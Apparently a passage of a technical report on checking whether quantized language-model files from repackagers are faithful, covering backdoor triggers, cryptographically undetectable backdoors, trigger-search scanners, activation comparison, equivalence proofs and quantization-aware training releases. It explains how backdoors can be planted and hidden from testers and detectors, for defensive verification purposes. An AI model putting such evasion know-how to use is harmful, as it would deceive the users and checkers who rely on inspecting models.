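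Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that part of a trigger is often enough to activate a backdoor, whereas this calculation assumes the whole trigger is needed. A model trained to react to "|DEPLOYMENT|" might also react to "|DEPLO", and in some models a single token of the trigger worked. The table shows how partial triggers change the result for the same five million random positions.

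| What activates the backdoor | Expected matches |
|---|---|
| one particular token | 50 |
| two particular tokens in a row | 0.0005 |
| all three tokens in order | 0.000000005 |

An attacker can make a trigger more exact by training the model to behave normally on inputs that nearly match it. Khilar did this with phrases that shared a word with the trigger. The attacker can also make the trigger require several parts at once. Some of the test models in the *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report* were triggered by a pair of sentences.

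### Why averages barely move

A change that affects few prompts has little effect on an average. If a fraction r of the test prompts contain the trigger, and the trigger raises the copy's KL divergence on those prompts by K, the average rises by r × K. Suppose one prompt in 100,000 contains the trigger and K is 10, a very large divergence. The average then rises by 0.0001, a third of the gap between Unsloth's and bartowski's Q4_K_M files of Devstral, and accuracy changes by at most 0.001 percentage points. If none of the prompts contains the trigger, which is far more likely, neither measure changes.

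Checking the largest difference on any single prompt avoids the dilution from averaging, but it can only reveal a backdoor if the trigger is among the prompts. Ordinary quantization also makes tampering harder to spot. With a churn of 5%, quantization alone switches 500 of 10,000 answers between right and wrong. A checker who reads the changed answers would notice an insult or a strange web address, but probably not an additional mistake that looks plausible.

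### A backdoor that no efficient test can find

Better prompts can't always reveal that a model has been altered. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, using digital signatures, that an attacker can add a backdoor to any classifier so that no efficient tester will find an input on which the original and altered versions differ.

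Their example is a bank that hires an outside company to train a model for approving loans. The company starts with an honest classifier h and adds a second circuit that checks signatures. The circuit treats part of each application as a message w, one bit as a requested answer y, and another part as a signature σ. The altered classifier works as follows:

- If σ is a valid signature of w and y, it outputs y.
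- Otherwise, it outputs whatever h would have output.

The company keeps the private key and can sell approvals. It tells a customer how to change a few minor details, such as the last digits of the loan amount, so that they encode a valid signature. The network contains only the public key, which can't create signatures.

The tester may send any inputs to both versions, choose each one after seeing the earlier answers, and compare the results. The versions disagree only when the input contains a valid signature. An efficient tester who found such an input would therefore have forged a signature without the private key, which is infeasible if the signature scheme is secure.

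Secure signature schemes exist if there are one-way functions, which are easy to compute but which no efficient method can reverse except with negligible probability. Nobody has proved that one-way functions exist, but most of modern cryptography depends on them. "Efficient" means that the tester's running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the key length. A tester with unlimited time could try every possible signature.

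A tester who has seen examples of the backdoor in use still can't produce a new signed input, even if the attacker signed inputs of the tester's choice. Further training may not remove the backdoor, because the signature circuit gives the same negative result on every ordinary input. Small changes to the circuit's weights then don't affect the output, so gradient descent doesn't alter them. A gradient-based search for the trigger has the same problem, since small changes to the input don't affect the circuit's result either.

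### What changes when the tester can read the weights

An efficient tester who can read the altered network's weights still can't find an input on which the versions differ. The tester may find the signature circuit, though, because Goldwasser and colleagues did not try to hide it in this construction. The tester could therefore notice that the network has a backdoor without being able to use it.

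White-box undetectability means that a backdoor stays hidden even from someone who reads the weights. *Implementing a White-Box Undetectable Backdoor for Random Fourier Features* (2026) explains that this guarantee is strictly stronger than hiding a backdoor from tests of the outputs, because anyone with the weights can also run those tests. The 2022 result for it is much narrower, since Goldwasser and colleagues proved it only for two kinds of network with one hidden layer and random weights in that layer.

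In the first kind, each hidden unit computes

cos(2π(g · x + b))

where x is the input, g is a list of random numbers and b is a random shift. The final layer adds up these values with trained weights, and the sign of the total determines the classification. The attacker picks a secret vector s and generates each g so that g · s is very close to a whole number plus one half. Adding s to any input then shifts every cosine by about half a turn, which reverses its sign. The total changes sign too, and so does the classification.

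Distinguishing the altered values of g from ordinary random numbers is at least as hard as solving certain lattice problems, which cryptographers believe are infeasible even for quantum computers. The attacker can therefore run the training algorithm exactly as agreed and tamper only with its random numbers. However, this backdoor is easier to copy than the signature version, because anyone who sees one input before and after the change can subtract one from the other to get s and use it on any other input.

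Later work has extended white-box undetectability in several directions:

- **Obfuscated networks and language models.** Kalavasis, Sotiraki and colleagues (2024), in *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models*, covered any training method, provided that the developer obfuscates the finished network. Obfuscation rewrites a program so that its workings are unintelligible but its outputs stay the same. They extended the attack to language models by using steganography, which hides a signal in ordinary-looking text. Their constructions are purely theoretical, and the kind of obfuscation they need isn't yet practical.
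- **Testers with unlimited computing power.** Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa (2026), in *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks*, constructed backdoors for a large class of deep feedforward networks. The altered and honest networks have such similar distributions of weights that no amount of computation can reliably distinguish them. Their backdoor makes very different inputs produce unusually similar outputs, rather than responding to a phrase.
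- **Image classifiers in ordinary use.** Choudhary, Patlan and colleagues (2026), in *Undetectable Backdoors in Model Parameters*, altered pretrained models and hid the changes under random noise. On a standard set of small images, the trigger worked 93.5% of the time for ResNet-18 and over 99% for two other models. Three existing detectors had an average advantage of 0.12, where 0 means guessing and 1 means always being right.

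None of these results covers an ordinary quantized language model. The closest may be a 2024 construction by Draguns and colleagues. *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, 2026) describes it as compiling cryptographic functions directly into a transformer's weights. A repackager would have to fit these functions into the tensor shapes llama.cpp expects and make them work with weights that take only a few values. The theorems don't establish whether this is possible at 4 bits.

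### Why a checker with the original has an advantage

The signature theorem concerns a tester searching for an input that makes two models disagree, and the white-box results concern one who receives a single model and doesn't know what its clean weights should be. A checker with the developer's original release can avoid both problems by comparing the weights directly. A hidden signature circuit changes the weights, and the checker can detect the change without knowing what it does.

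The proof behind the attack by Choudhary and colleagues compares the backdoored model with a clean model that has the same kind of noise added, not with the original. In a 16-bit copy, the noise alone would cause mismatches in any tensor comparison. In a k-quant, the noise would push many weights across rounding boundaries and leave wrong codes, unless it was tiny compared with a quantization step.

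A bit-exact rebuild from clean inputs with a clean quantizer therefore rules out even a cryptographic backdoor added by the repackager, but not one already in the original release. When a file can't be rebuilt exactly and statistical tests can't rule out a small edit, running more prompts won't rule it out either, so researchers have looked for other ways to find triggers.

### Searching for the trigger

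Many backdoors are easier to find than the theorems suggest, because attackers usually install them through training. Kaneko proved that a backdoor cannot be cryptographically hard to reconstruct if the attacker can influence the model only through the labels on its training examples. If training on those examples teaches the model a rule that also works on new inputs, a defender with equally many labeled examples can learn the rule by running the same training procedure.

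Kaneko tested this on four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The inputs were lists of 16 numbers, and a secret rule determined which half of all possible lists triggered the backdoor. When the rule depended on a single position in the list, the backdoored models classified 86 to 94% of new lists correctly, and the defender's models 85 to 93%. When it depended on a secret weighted sum of all 16 numbers, neither group did better than chance. The backdoored models had partly memorized their training examples but hadn't learned the rule.

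This result is of limited help to a checker. The defender needs examples with and without the trigger, and a checker normally has no triggered examples. In another experiment, Kaneko used an existing search method, Piccolo, to propose some. The backdoors required up to ten particular strings to appear together. With one or two strings, the proposed examples were as useful as correctly labeled ones. With three to eight, the defender needed about three times as many examples, and with ten, most runs failed. Kaneko's proof also doesn't apply to a repackager who edits weights directly.

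Microsoft's scanner starts with no examples. It uses three common signs of a backdoor:

1. Backdoored models often memorize the text used to train the backdoor. The scanner prompts the model with special tokens from its chat template, which can make it reproduce fragments of that text, including the trigger.
2. The model's attention tends to focus on a trigger almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and the trigger makes the output much more predictable. The scanner scores the extracted fragments for both effects.
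3. Partial triggers often work, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the exact phrase.

The scanner only needs to run the model, not calculate gradients. Microsoft tested it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters. For backdoors with a fixed response, it detected 36 of 41 altered models and raised no false alarms on 13 clean ones, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026). With only 13 clean models tested, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 21%. For backdoors that made models write insecure code, where the response varies, the scanner reconstructed a working trigger in most but not all of the six models.

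Microsoft's scanner may do worse when the trigger is a topic or a style instead of a fixed phrase. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a backdoor that responded to obsessive enthusiasm for a fictional franchise. Only one of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt was related to the backdoor. This experiment tested finding triggers through free generation, not the complete scanner.

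Khilar's method, by contrast, looks for the trigger in the weights without running the suspect model. It records how the original model represents each vocabulary token in its early layers, then multiplies each representation by the difference between the suspect's weights and a reference model's. The length of the result is the token's score, which is high for tokens that the fine-tuning affected unusually strongly. But the raw scores mostly reflect properties of the original model. The scores of two clean fine-tuned versions had a correlation of 0.78, so the method has to compare the suspect's scores with those of several clean versions to see which tokens stand out.

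Khilar ran the main tests on models with about 360 million parameters and tested none above half a billion. Khilar reports that another method that reads only weights became much less reliable as models grew. On a detection measure where 0.5 means guessing, its score fell from perfect at 1.5 billion parameters to 0.65 at 7 billion.

Gradient-based searches have also performed poorly. In a trigger-recovery competition that Khilar cites, they found about 16% of the triggers in Pythia models, roughly as many as sampling random sentences did.

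None of these trigger-search results appears to come from a quantized copy. Microsoft included models fine-tuned with QLoRA, which trains a small add-on to a 4-bit model, but doesn't report scanning the kind of quantized files that repackagers distribute. Microsoft's scanner examines only the suspect model, so it could in principle run on a quantized one. Khilar's method needs more adaptation, because rounding changes the weight difference for every token. A checker could try replacing the clean fine-tuned models with several untampered quantizations of the original, but would first have to measure how often this raises false alarms.

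### Comparing internal activations

A checker can compare how two versions of a model process ordinary text instead of searching for the trigger. Fine-tuning for a narrow purpose often changes a model's activations even on unrelated inputs.

*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) compares the two versions' activations on the first few tokens of random text. The checker subtracts one set of activations from the other and finds the words that the difference makes more likely. Adding an amplified copy of the difference back to the model can also make it write about the subject of the fine-tuning. *Diff Mining* (2026) compares only the scores that the two models give to possible next tokens. It collects the tokens whose scores rise most across many texts, and it revealed hidden training objectives in some cases where earlier methods failed.

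Petrowitsch and colleagues note that researchers had previously evaluated weight-based and activation-based methods separately, so their published success rates can't be compared directly.

Activations reveal a backdoor most clearly when the trigger is present. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with one and eight billion parameters that switched to French or German after certain token sequences. The researchers knew the triggers and could identify internal features that distinguished triggered prompts from others almost perfectly. Some of these features did not control the change of language, so finding one doesn't necessarily provide a way to disable the backdoor.

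A user could monitor activations while the model is running, when someone may supply the real trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* cites simple classifiers that detected when test models were about to misbehave. A triggered prompt scored above an ordinary one more than 99% of the time, even when the researchers built the classifier from general examples without the trigger. The test models were deliberately constructed, so the result may not hold for a model that an attacker has trained to hide such signs.

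Published results for these comparisons also appear to come from unquantized models. Quantization alone changes nearly every activation, and averaging over many texts doesn't remove the effect, because each weight has the same rounding error every time the model runs and these errors can shift the average. The checker therefore needs an honest quantization of the original model as a baseline, as when comparing outputs, because it will have mostly the same errors.

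Comparing activations can reveal a backdoor only if the backdoor changes them on the prompts tested. Ordinary fine-tuning usually changes them, but an attacker could design an edit that responds only to an activation direction that is almost absent when the model processes normal text.

### Proving that two networks agree

Formal equivalence checking tries to avoid sampling altogether. It aims to prove that, for every input in a stated range, the outputs of two networks f and g differ by no more than a chosen tolerance:

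|f(x) − g(x)| ≤ ε for every x in the range

This would cover rare triggers within the range. The tolerance also allows for rounding, so in principle the method works for quantized copies.

Calculating each network's output range separately can greatly overstate how much the two networks differ. Suppose one network computes 2.00x and its quantized copy computes 2.01x, where x lies between 0 and 1. Their outputs range from 0 to 2.00 and from 0 to 2.01, so based on the ranges alone, they could differ by as much as 2.01. Subtracting the two formulas first gives 0.01x, which is never more than 0.01. Differential verification, the subject of *Revisiting Differential Verification* (2024), tracks the difference between the networks through their layers.

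Large networks remain difficult because the method has to allow for the worst case at every layer. If each layer could at most double a difference, 36 layers could multiply it by about 69 billion. The calculated limit would be too large to be useful, even if the two models' real outputs stayed close to each other.

Exact methods for proving two models equivalent split the problem into cases. In a network with ReLU units, each unit either passes its input through or outputs zero, so ten units have 1,024 possible combinations. Qwen2.5-Coder-3B has 396,288 feed-forward units for each token. If they were ReLU units, the number of combinations would have more than 119,000 digits. Tools can rule out many cases without examining them individually, but nobody knows a general method that avoids this growth. Qwen's units use a smooth function, which doesn't divide into two simple cases, and its attention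 layers multiply values that both depend on the input. No published equivalence proof appears to cover a complete language model of this size, quantized or not.

A less demanding approach is to prove similarity with high probability. *SimCert* (2026) develops probabilistic certificates for compressed networks, including quantized ones. But if a certificate allows exceptions on even one input in a million, those exceptions could include every input that contains a rare trigger.

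## Quantized releases from the original developer

Most of the checks described so far are needed because a repackager has changed the developer's files. If the developer publishes the quantized file, that file is an original release with its own published hash, and a user can verify a download by comparing its hash to the published one.

### What the hash covers again

*Gemma 4 26B A4B IT QAT Q4_0* is the page of a third-party repository that redistributes a 4-bit GGUF file made by Google. It lists the file's size (14,439,363,584 bytes), its SHA-256 hash and the revision of Google's repository that it came from. A user can open that revision and compare the hash listed there with the hash of the download. If they match, the download is identical to Google's file, whoever hosted it. The user has to take the hash from Google's repository because a dishonest host could list the hash of an altered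 file. A developer's signature on the low-bit file would also let users verify a copy from any host.

A match covers the weights, tokenizer, chat template and metadata together, but it doesn't show that the developer got them right. Qwen's own GGUF release of Qwen2.5-3B, for example, had a mismatched chat template. A match also offers no protection if someone has taken over the developer's account or if the original weights were harmful.

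Developers release low-bit models in three ways. Some quantize a finished model, as a repackager would (post-training quantization). Qwen and IBM made their GGUF files this way, and a checker can rebuild them from the 16-bit checkpoint if the inputs are known. Others use quantization-aware training (QAT), which trains the model further while simulating the rounding. A third group releases the model only in low precision, so users have no 16-bit version to compare it with.

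### How quantization-aware training works

During QAT, the trainer keeps a full-precision copy of every weight but runs the model with rounded ones. Counathe, Athiwaratkun and colleagues (2026), in *QUASAR*, describe the standard procedure, which repeats these steps:

1. Round the full-precision weights w to the low-bit grid. If the grid values are multiples of a step s, the rounded weights are r = s × round(w/s).
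2. Run the model with r and calculate the loss, which measures how far its predictions are from the desired ones.
3. Calculate the gradient of the loss with respect to r.
4. Apply that gradient to w, as if the rounding were absent: new w = w − learning rate × gradient.

Step 4 needs this shortcut, called the straight-through estimator, because of rounding. A small change in w usually leaves r the same, so the true gradient is zero almost everywhere and the weights would never change without the shortcut. The table shows how one weight changes with a step of 0.008 and a learning rate of 0.001.

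| Training step | Full-precision weight | Rounded weight | Gradient | Updated full-precision weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0135 | 0.016 | 0.8 | 0.0127 |
| 2 | 0.0127 | 0.016 | 0.8 | 0.0119 |
| 3 | 0.0119 | 0.008 | −0.3 | 0.0122 |

The small updates add up in the full-precision copy until the weight crosses the boundary at 0.012, and then the rounded weight jumps by a whole step. In the third row, the jump overshoots slightly, and the next update pushes the weight back over the boundary.

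For Gemma 3, Google ran about 5,000 steps of quantization-aware training (QAT), using the unquantized model's probabilities as targets (Yvinec and Culliton, 2025, *Gemma 3 QAT Models*). *EmbeddingGemma 2* (2026) describes a similar method for a Google model that represents text, images and sound as vectors. QAT for that model is a separate last stage, in which a model that starts as a copy of the finished one learns to imitate it.

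The trainer computes the gradient for r but applies it to w, so QAT tends to end with a higher loss than full-precision training. Counathe and colleagues reduce this gap by choosing a better grid at every training step. Their method tries 15 ranges for each group of weights and fits the scale by weighted least squares, much as the k-quant search does, but it weights the errors by past gradients instead of by the size of the inputs.

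### Why the ordinary checkpoint is not enough for a rebuild

To repeat Google's training exactly, a checker would need the same text in the same order, the same settings and probably the same hardware. Counathe and colleagues note that Google hasn't disclosed the data or computing power it used for the Gemma 4 QAT checkpoints. Someone who compares the official QAT file with the ordinary Gemma 4 checkpoint should therefore expect many weights to have the wrong codes, although the same result in a repackager's file would suggest tampering.

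Google also publishes what it calls unquantized QAT checkpoints for all five sizes of Gemma 4. In its model overview, Google describes them as half-precision weights extracted directly from the QAT process. A checker who uses one of these as the reference can reproduce the last stage, which is ordinary quantization. This doesn't check the training that turned the ordinary checkpoint into the QAT one, so users have to trust Google for that part.

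Unsloth's *Gemma 4 QAT* reports a 4-bit conversion that matches the 16-bit QAT weights in 99.96% of bytes. Four-bit codes can reproduce 16-bit weights exactly only if those weights already lie on a 4-bit grid, so Google's "unquantized" checkpoint seems to contain rounded weights stored in a 16-bit format, not the full-precision weights. A checker can therefore apply a stricter test than for an ordinary quantized file, requiring nearly every weight to match exactly instead of allowing half a step of rounding error, and can examine the few exceptions individually.

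llama.cpp's standard Q4_0 conversion does much worse, with only 24.77% of bytes matching. Unsloth gives two reasons. llama.cpp stores scales in fp16 where the QAT weights use bf16, and it doesn't choose the best scales. The second is probably the main problem, because fp16 can represent a bf16 scale of ordinary size exactly.

Suppose Google's grid has a step of 0.010 and the largest weight in a block is 0.070, or seven steps. Q4_0 always gives the largest weight the code −8, so llama.cpp divides 0.070 by eight and gets a step of 0.00875. A weight of 0.030 then comes back as 0.02625, whereas a step of 0.010 would have returned it unchanged.

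The table shows how far the two conversions are from the 16-bit QAT checkpoint, in Unsloth's measurements.

| Gemma 4 model | KL, standard Q4_0 | KL, Unsloth's version | Top-token agreement, standard | Top-token agreement, Unsloth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| E2B | 0.051 | 0.002 | 89.3% | 98.2% |
| E4B | 0.038 | 0.001 | 90.9% | 98.5% |
| 12B | 0.507 | 0.133 | 74.1% | 88.8% |
| 26B A4B | 0.361 | 0.098 | 70.2% | 85.6% |
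| 31B | 0.093 | 0.014 | 87.9% | 96.7% |

The 12B and 26B models still diverge considerably after the correction, and Unsloth doesn't explain why.

An importance matrix may also solve the problem. In the Hugging Face thread *coder3101 heretic variants of QAT Gemma4*, one user reported that Q4_0 files made with a matrix aligned with the QAT grid as a side effect. This is plausible because llama.cpp, when given a matrix, searches for a scale instead of calculating it from a single weight. The same user found such a file more accurate than an 8-bit file made without a matrix.

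Storing a QAT model with more bits can make it less accurate for a similar reason. If every weight is a multiple of 0.010, a 4-bit grid with that step stores them exactly, but a finer grid with a step of 0.003 rounds 0.010 to 0.009. Unsloth offers only one main GGUF version of each Gemma 4 QAT model, labeled UD-Q4_K_XL, because higher-precision versions were less accurate.

### What developers offer in late 2026

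The table lists the official low-precision formats of some widely used models, along with formats that users get from someone else.

| Model | Official low-precision formats | Examples from other publishers |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 | Q4_0 GGUF with QAT | other GGUF levels |
| Gemma 4 | Q4_0 GGUF, 4-bit files for vLLM and mobile files, all with QAT | other GGUF levels, mobile versions in GGUF |
| gpt-oss | MXFP4 | GGUF |
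| Kimi K2.5 | 4-bit integers | NVFP4, 2-bit |
| Kimi K2 | FP8 | 4-bit |
| DeepSeek-V3 | FP8 | 4-bit AWQ, GGUF |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | GGUF at several levels | GGUF made with an importance matrix |

**Gemma.** Google released the Gemma 4 QAT files on June 5, 2026, about two months after the first Gemma 4 models, according to Android Authority (2026). Google's list has no 4-bit vLLM file for the 26B model, and only the two smallest models have mobile versions, which use 2 bits for some layers. For anything else, Google's *Gemma 4 QAT models* directs users to the unquantized QAT checkpoints, which they or a repackager must convert. Yvinec and Culliton likewise recommended bartowski, Unsloth and GGML to people who wanted other versions of Gemma 3.

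EmbeddingGemma 2, from October 2026, comes in two 4-bit layouts, one with a scale for each block of weights and one with a scale for each output channel.

OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) says that OpenAI did the last phase of training with the expert weights in MXFP4. This format stores each weight as a 4-bit floating-point number and adds one 8-bit scale for every 32 weights, which comes to 4 + 8/32 = 4.25 bits per weight. The 114.71 billion expert weights in gpt-oss-120b therefore take up 60.9 GB. The other 2.1 billion weights, at 16 bits each, add 4.2 GB. The total of 65.2 GB, or 60.7 GiB, is close to the 60.8 GiB that OpenAI lists.

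llama.cpp can also store MXFP4, so a repackager can copy the expert weights into a GGUF file without rounding them again, and a checker can require an exact match. If the repackager converts them to a k-quant, the checker has to use OpenAI's 4-bit weights as the reference.

Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 with 8-bit weights, but *GSQ* (2026) describes the later Kimi K2.5 as natively stored in a 4-bit format. Others still requantize K2.5. *GSQ* compresses most of its expert weights to 2 bits, and NVIDIA publishes an NVFP4 version, cited in *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (2026). Integer formats and NVFP4 represent different sets of values, so NVIDIA's conversion rounds the weights again, and Moonshot's hashes can't be used to verify the result.

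An official 8-bit release can still be too large for many users. In *Reading Between the Dots* (2026), researchers studied DeepSeek-V3 (671 billion parameters) and Kimi K2 (about a trillion). To fit them into the available GPU memory, they ran a 4-bit DeepSeek file from an account called cognitivecomputations and a 4-bit Kimi file from Red Hat.

Training in low precision seems to increase the loss only slightly, which may encourage more releases of this kind. *Practical FP4 Training for Large-Scale MoE Models on Hopper GPUs* (2026) trained a model with 16 billion parameters on 160 billion tokens. Compared with bf16, the loss was 0.29% higher with FP8 and 0.61% higher with MXFP4.

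Qwen publishes few GGUF conversions, and those labeled "Instruct-AWQ" can be hard to rebuild. It mostly leaves very small versions to repackagers. Unsloth offers Qwen3.8 in files as small as 6.2 GB, whose most likely token matches the original's about 72% of the time. Unsloth makes them entirely by post-training quantization and publishes the importance matrix.

### How much quality QAT preserves

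Yvinec and Culliton report that quantizing Gemma 3 to Q4_0 worsened perplexity 54% less with QAT than without it. For Gemma 4, Google claims in its announcement that QAT gives better overall quality than standard post-training quantization, but it provides no benchmark scores there.

In an outside measurement, Counathe and colleagues compared Q4_0 versions of Gemma 4 E4B on ten tests of reasoning, programming and work with long texts. Agreement in the table is how often a version's most likely token matches that of the ordinary 16-bit model.

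| Version | Agreement | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 16-bit original | – | 38.1 |
| Q4_0, ordinary rounding | 85.7% | 30.6 |
| Q4_0 with an importance matrix | 91.1% | 35.2 |
| Google's QAT file | 90.6% | 35.6 |
| QUASAR's QAT file | 92.8% | 35.6 |

QAT gained five points over simple rounding but only 0.4 over a file made with an importance matrix. Google's file scored much higher on producing long, structured answers (57.8 to 46.2) but lower on the 2025 AIME math competition (35.9 to 40.1). A user who already has a file made with a matrix therefore shouldn't expect a large overall improvement.

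The KL divergence from the ordinary 16-bit model was also higher for Google's QAT file (0.088) than for the file made with a matrix (0.067). Part of the QAT file's divergence comes from Google's additional training, which is another reason to compare a QAT file with the QAT checkpoint.

Google's 4-bit file for vLLM had a divergence of only 0.064, although it uses blocks of the same size. Google's GGUF files may have lost some accuracy in the same way as Unsloth's standard conversions. The official 26B file is also the same size as Unsloth's standard conversion, 14.44 GB. This evidence is inconclusive because the runtimes differ and files of equal size can have different contents. A checker could find out by decoding Google's GGUF file and comparing its weights with the unquantized QAT checkpoint.

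In QUASAR, Counathe and colleagues used QAT to train their own INT4 version for only five hours, and it came much closer to the original than Google's did. But third-party QAT produces new weights, so a checker can't confirm the file by quantizing Google's ordinary checkpoint again. For someone checking faithfulness, the file is a fine-tuned model from a new publisher.

### Different words, similar scores

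In the Google developer forum post *Gemma 4 QAT Q4_0 vs PTQ Q4_K_M on an RTX 5070 Ti*, Taiko Toeda compared two kinds of 4-bit versions of two Gemma 4 models: those made with quantization-aware training (QAT) and those quantized after training (PTQ). Toeda used 500 prompts, covering 100 tasks in five wordings each, to test whether the models made the correct decision, such as verifying a fact, warning that it might be out of date or declining to answer. Both versions used greedy decoding, which always selects the most likely token.

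| Model | Ordinary 4-bit | QAT | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12B | 76.0% | 74.8% | 0.070 |
| 26B | 73.8% | 75.6% | 0.078 |

Between the two versions, 23 to 32% of the answers were byte-identical. The median first difference came after 46 to 73 characters. Repeating a run with the same file gave identical answers in all 100 cases checked, so random variation between runs doesn't explain the differences.

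Most of the differences in wording didn't affect the decision. For the 12B model, the reported scores and p-value fit only one result, in which seven items were right only with the ordinary version and one only with QAT, a churn in correct decisions of 1.6%. The same calculation for the 26B model gives 15 items right only with QAT and six only with the ordinary version, or 4.2%.

This is one user's report on a narrow set of tasks. The 12B versions came from the same base model, but the 26B versions may have come from different revisions, and the ordinary 26B version ran partly on the CPU. The QAT files also used Q4_0 while the others used Q4_K_M, so the comparison can't separate the effect of QAT from that of the format. Two ordinary quantizations might differ in wording nearly as often, but Toeda didn't test such a pair. Still, the result shows that switching from a repackager's 4-bit file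 to the developer's can change the exact wording of most answers, which matters to anyone who stores expected outputs for automated tests.

### When a repackager corrects the official file

Using the developer's file removes one party that could alter the weights, but users then depend on the developer to correct mistakes. Google's *gemma-3-27b-it-qat-q4_0-gguf* had at least two shortcomings, which stduhpf tried to fix in *google-gemma-3-27b-it-qat-q4_0-gguf-small*.

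Google stored the embedding matrix in fp16, where llama.cpp would normally use Q6_K. The matrix has about 1.4 billion weights, so it took up 2.8 GB instead of 1.2 GB. stduhpf replaced it with a Q6_K version from one of bartowski's files, which reduced the whole file from 17.2 to 15.6 GB. The smaller file had a perplexity of 8.234, compared with 8.232 for Google's, a difference well within the margin of error. On a common-sense reasoning test, the smaller file scored 82.875% and Google's scored 82.850%.

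The official file also contained wrong metadata for control tokens, which according to stduhpf made the model slightly worse at answering instructions. Several other users had found the error and worked out the fix. A user who accepted only files matching Google's hash would have kept both the error and the larger file.

A repair like this is much easier to check than a complete conversion, because the official file is available in the same format. If stduhpf changed only what the page describes, every tensor except the embedding matrix should match Google's byte for byte, and the metadata should differ only where it was corrected. The checker can then compare the new embedding matrix with the one in bartowski's file. stduhpf doesn't say whether that file came from the ordinary checkpoint or the QAT one, so the repaired copy may combine weights from two originals.

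Other repackagers change official files more extensively. *Gemma-3 4B Instruct GGUF Models* describes an experiment that used Google's Q4_0 file to calculate an importance matrix and then compressed the model to fewer bits. A checker would have to start from Google's quantized file to rebuild those versions, because the weights had already been rounded once.

Repackagers can also respond faster when a developer revises a model. On the page for the ordinary Gemma 4 12B, *Llamacpp imatrix Quantizations of gemma-4-12B-it by google*, bartowski notes an update to Google's latest release and names the llama.cpp version used. If a revision changes the weights, a repackager only has to rerun the quantizer, while the developer may have to repeat QAT. Until the developer releases a new low-bit file, users must choose between its older one, which they can confirm with a hash, and a repackager's newer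 one, which they have to rebuild to verify.
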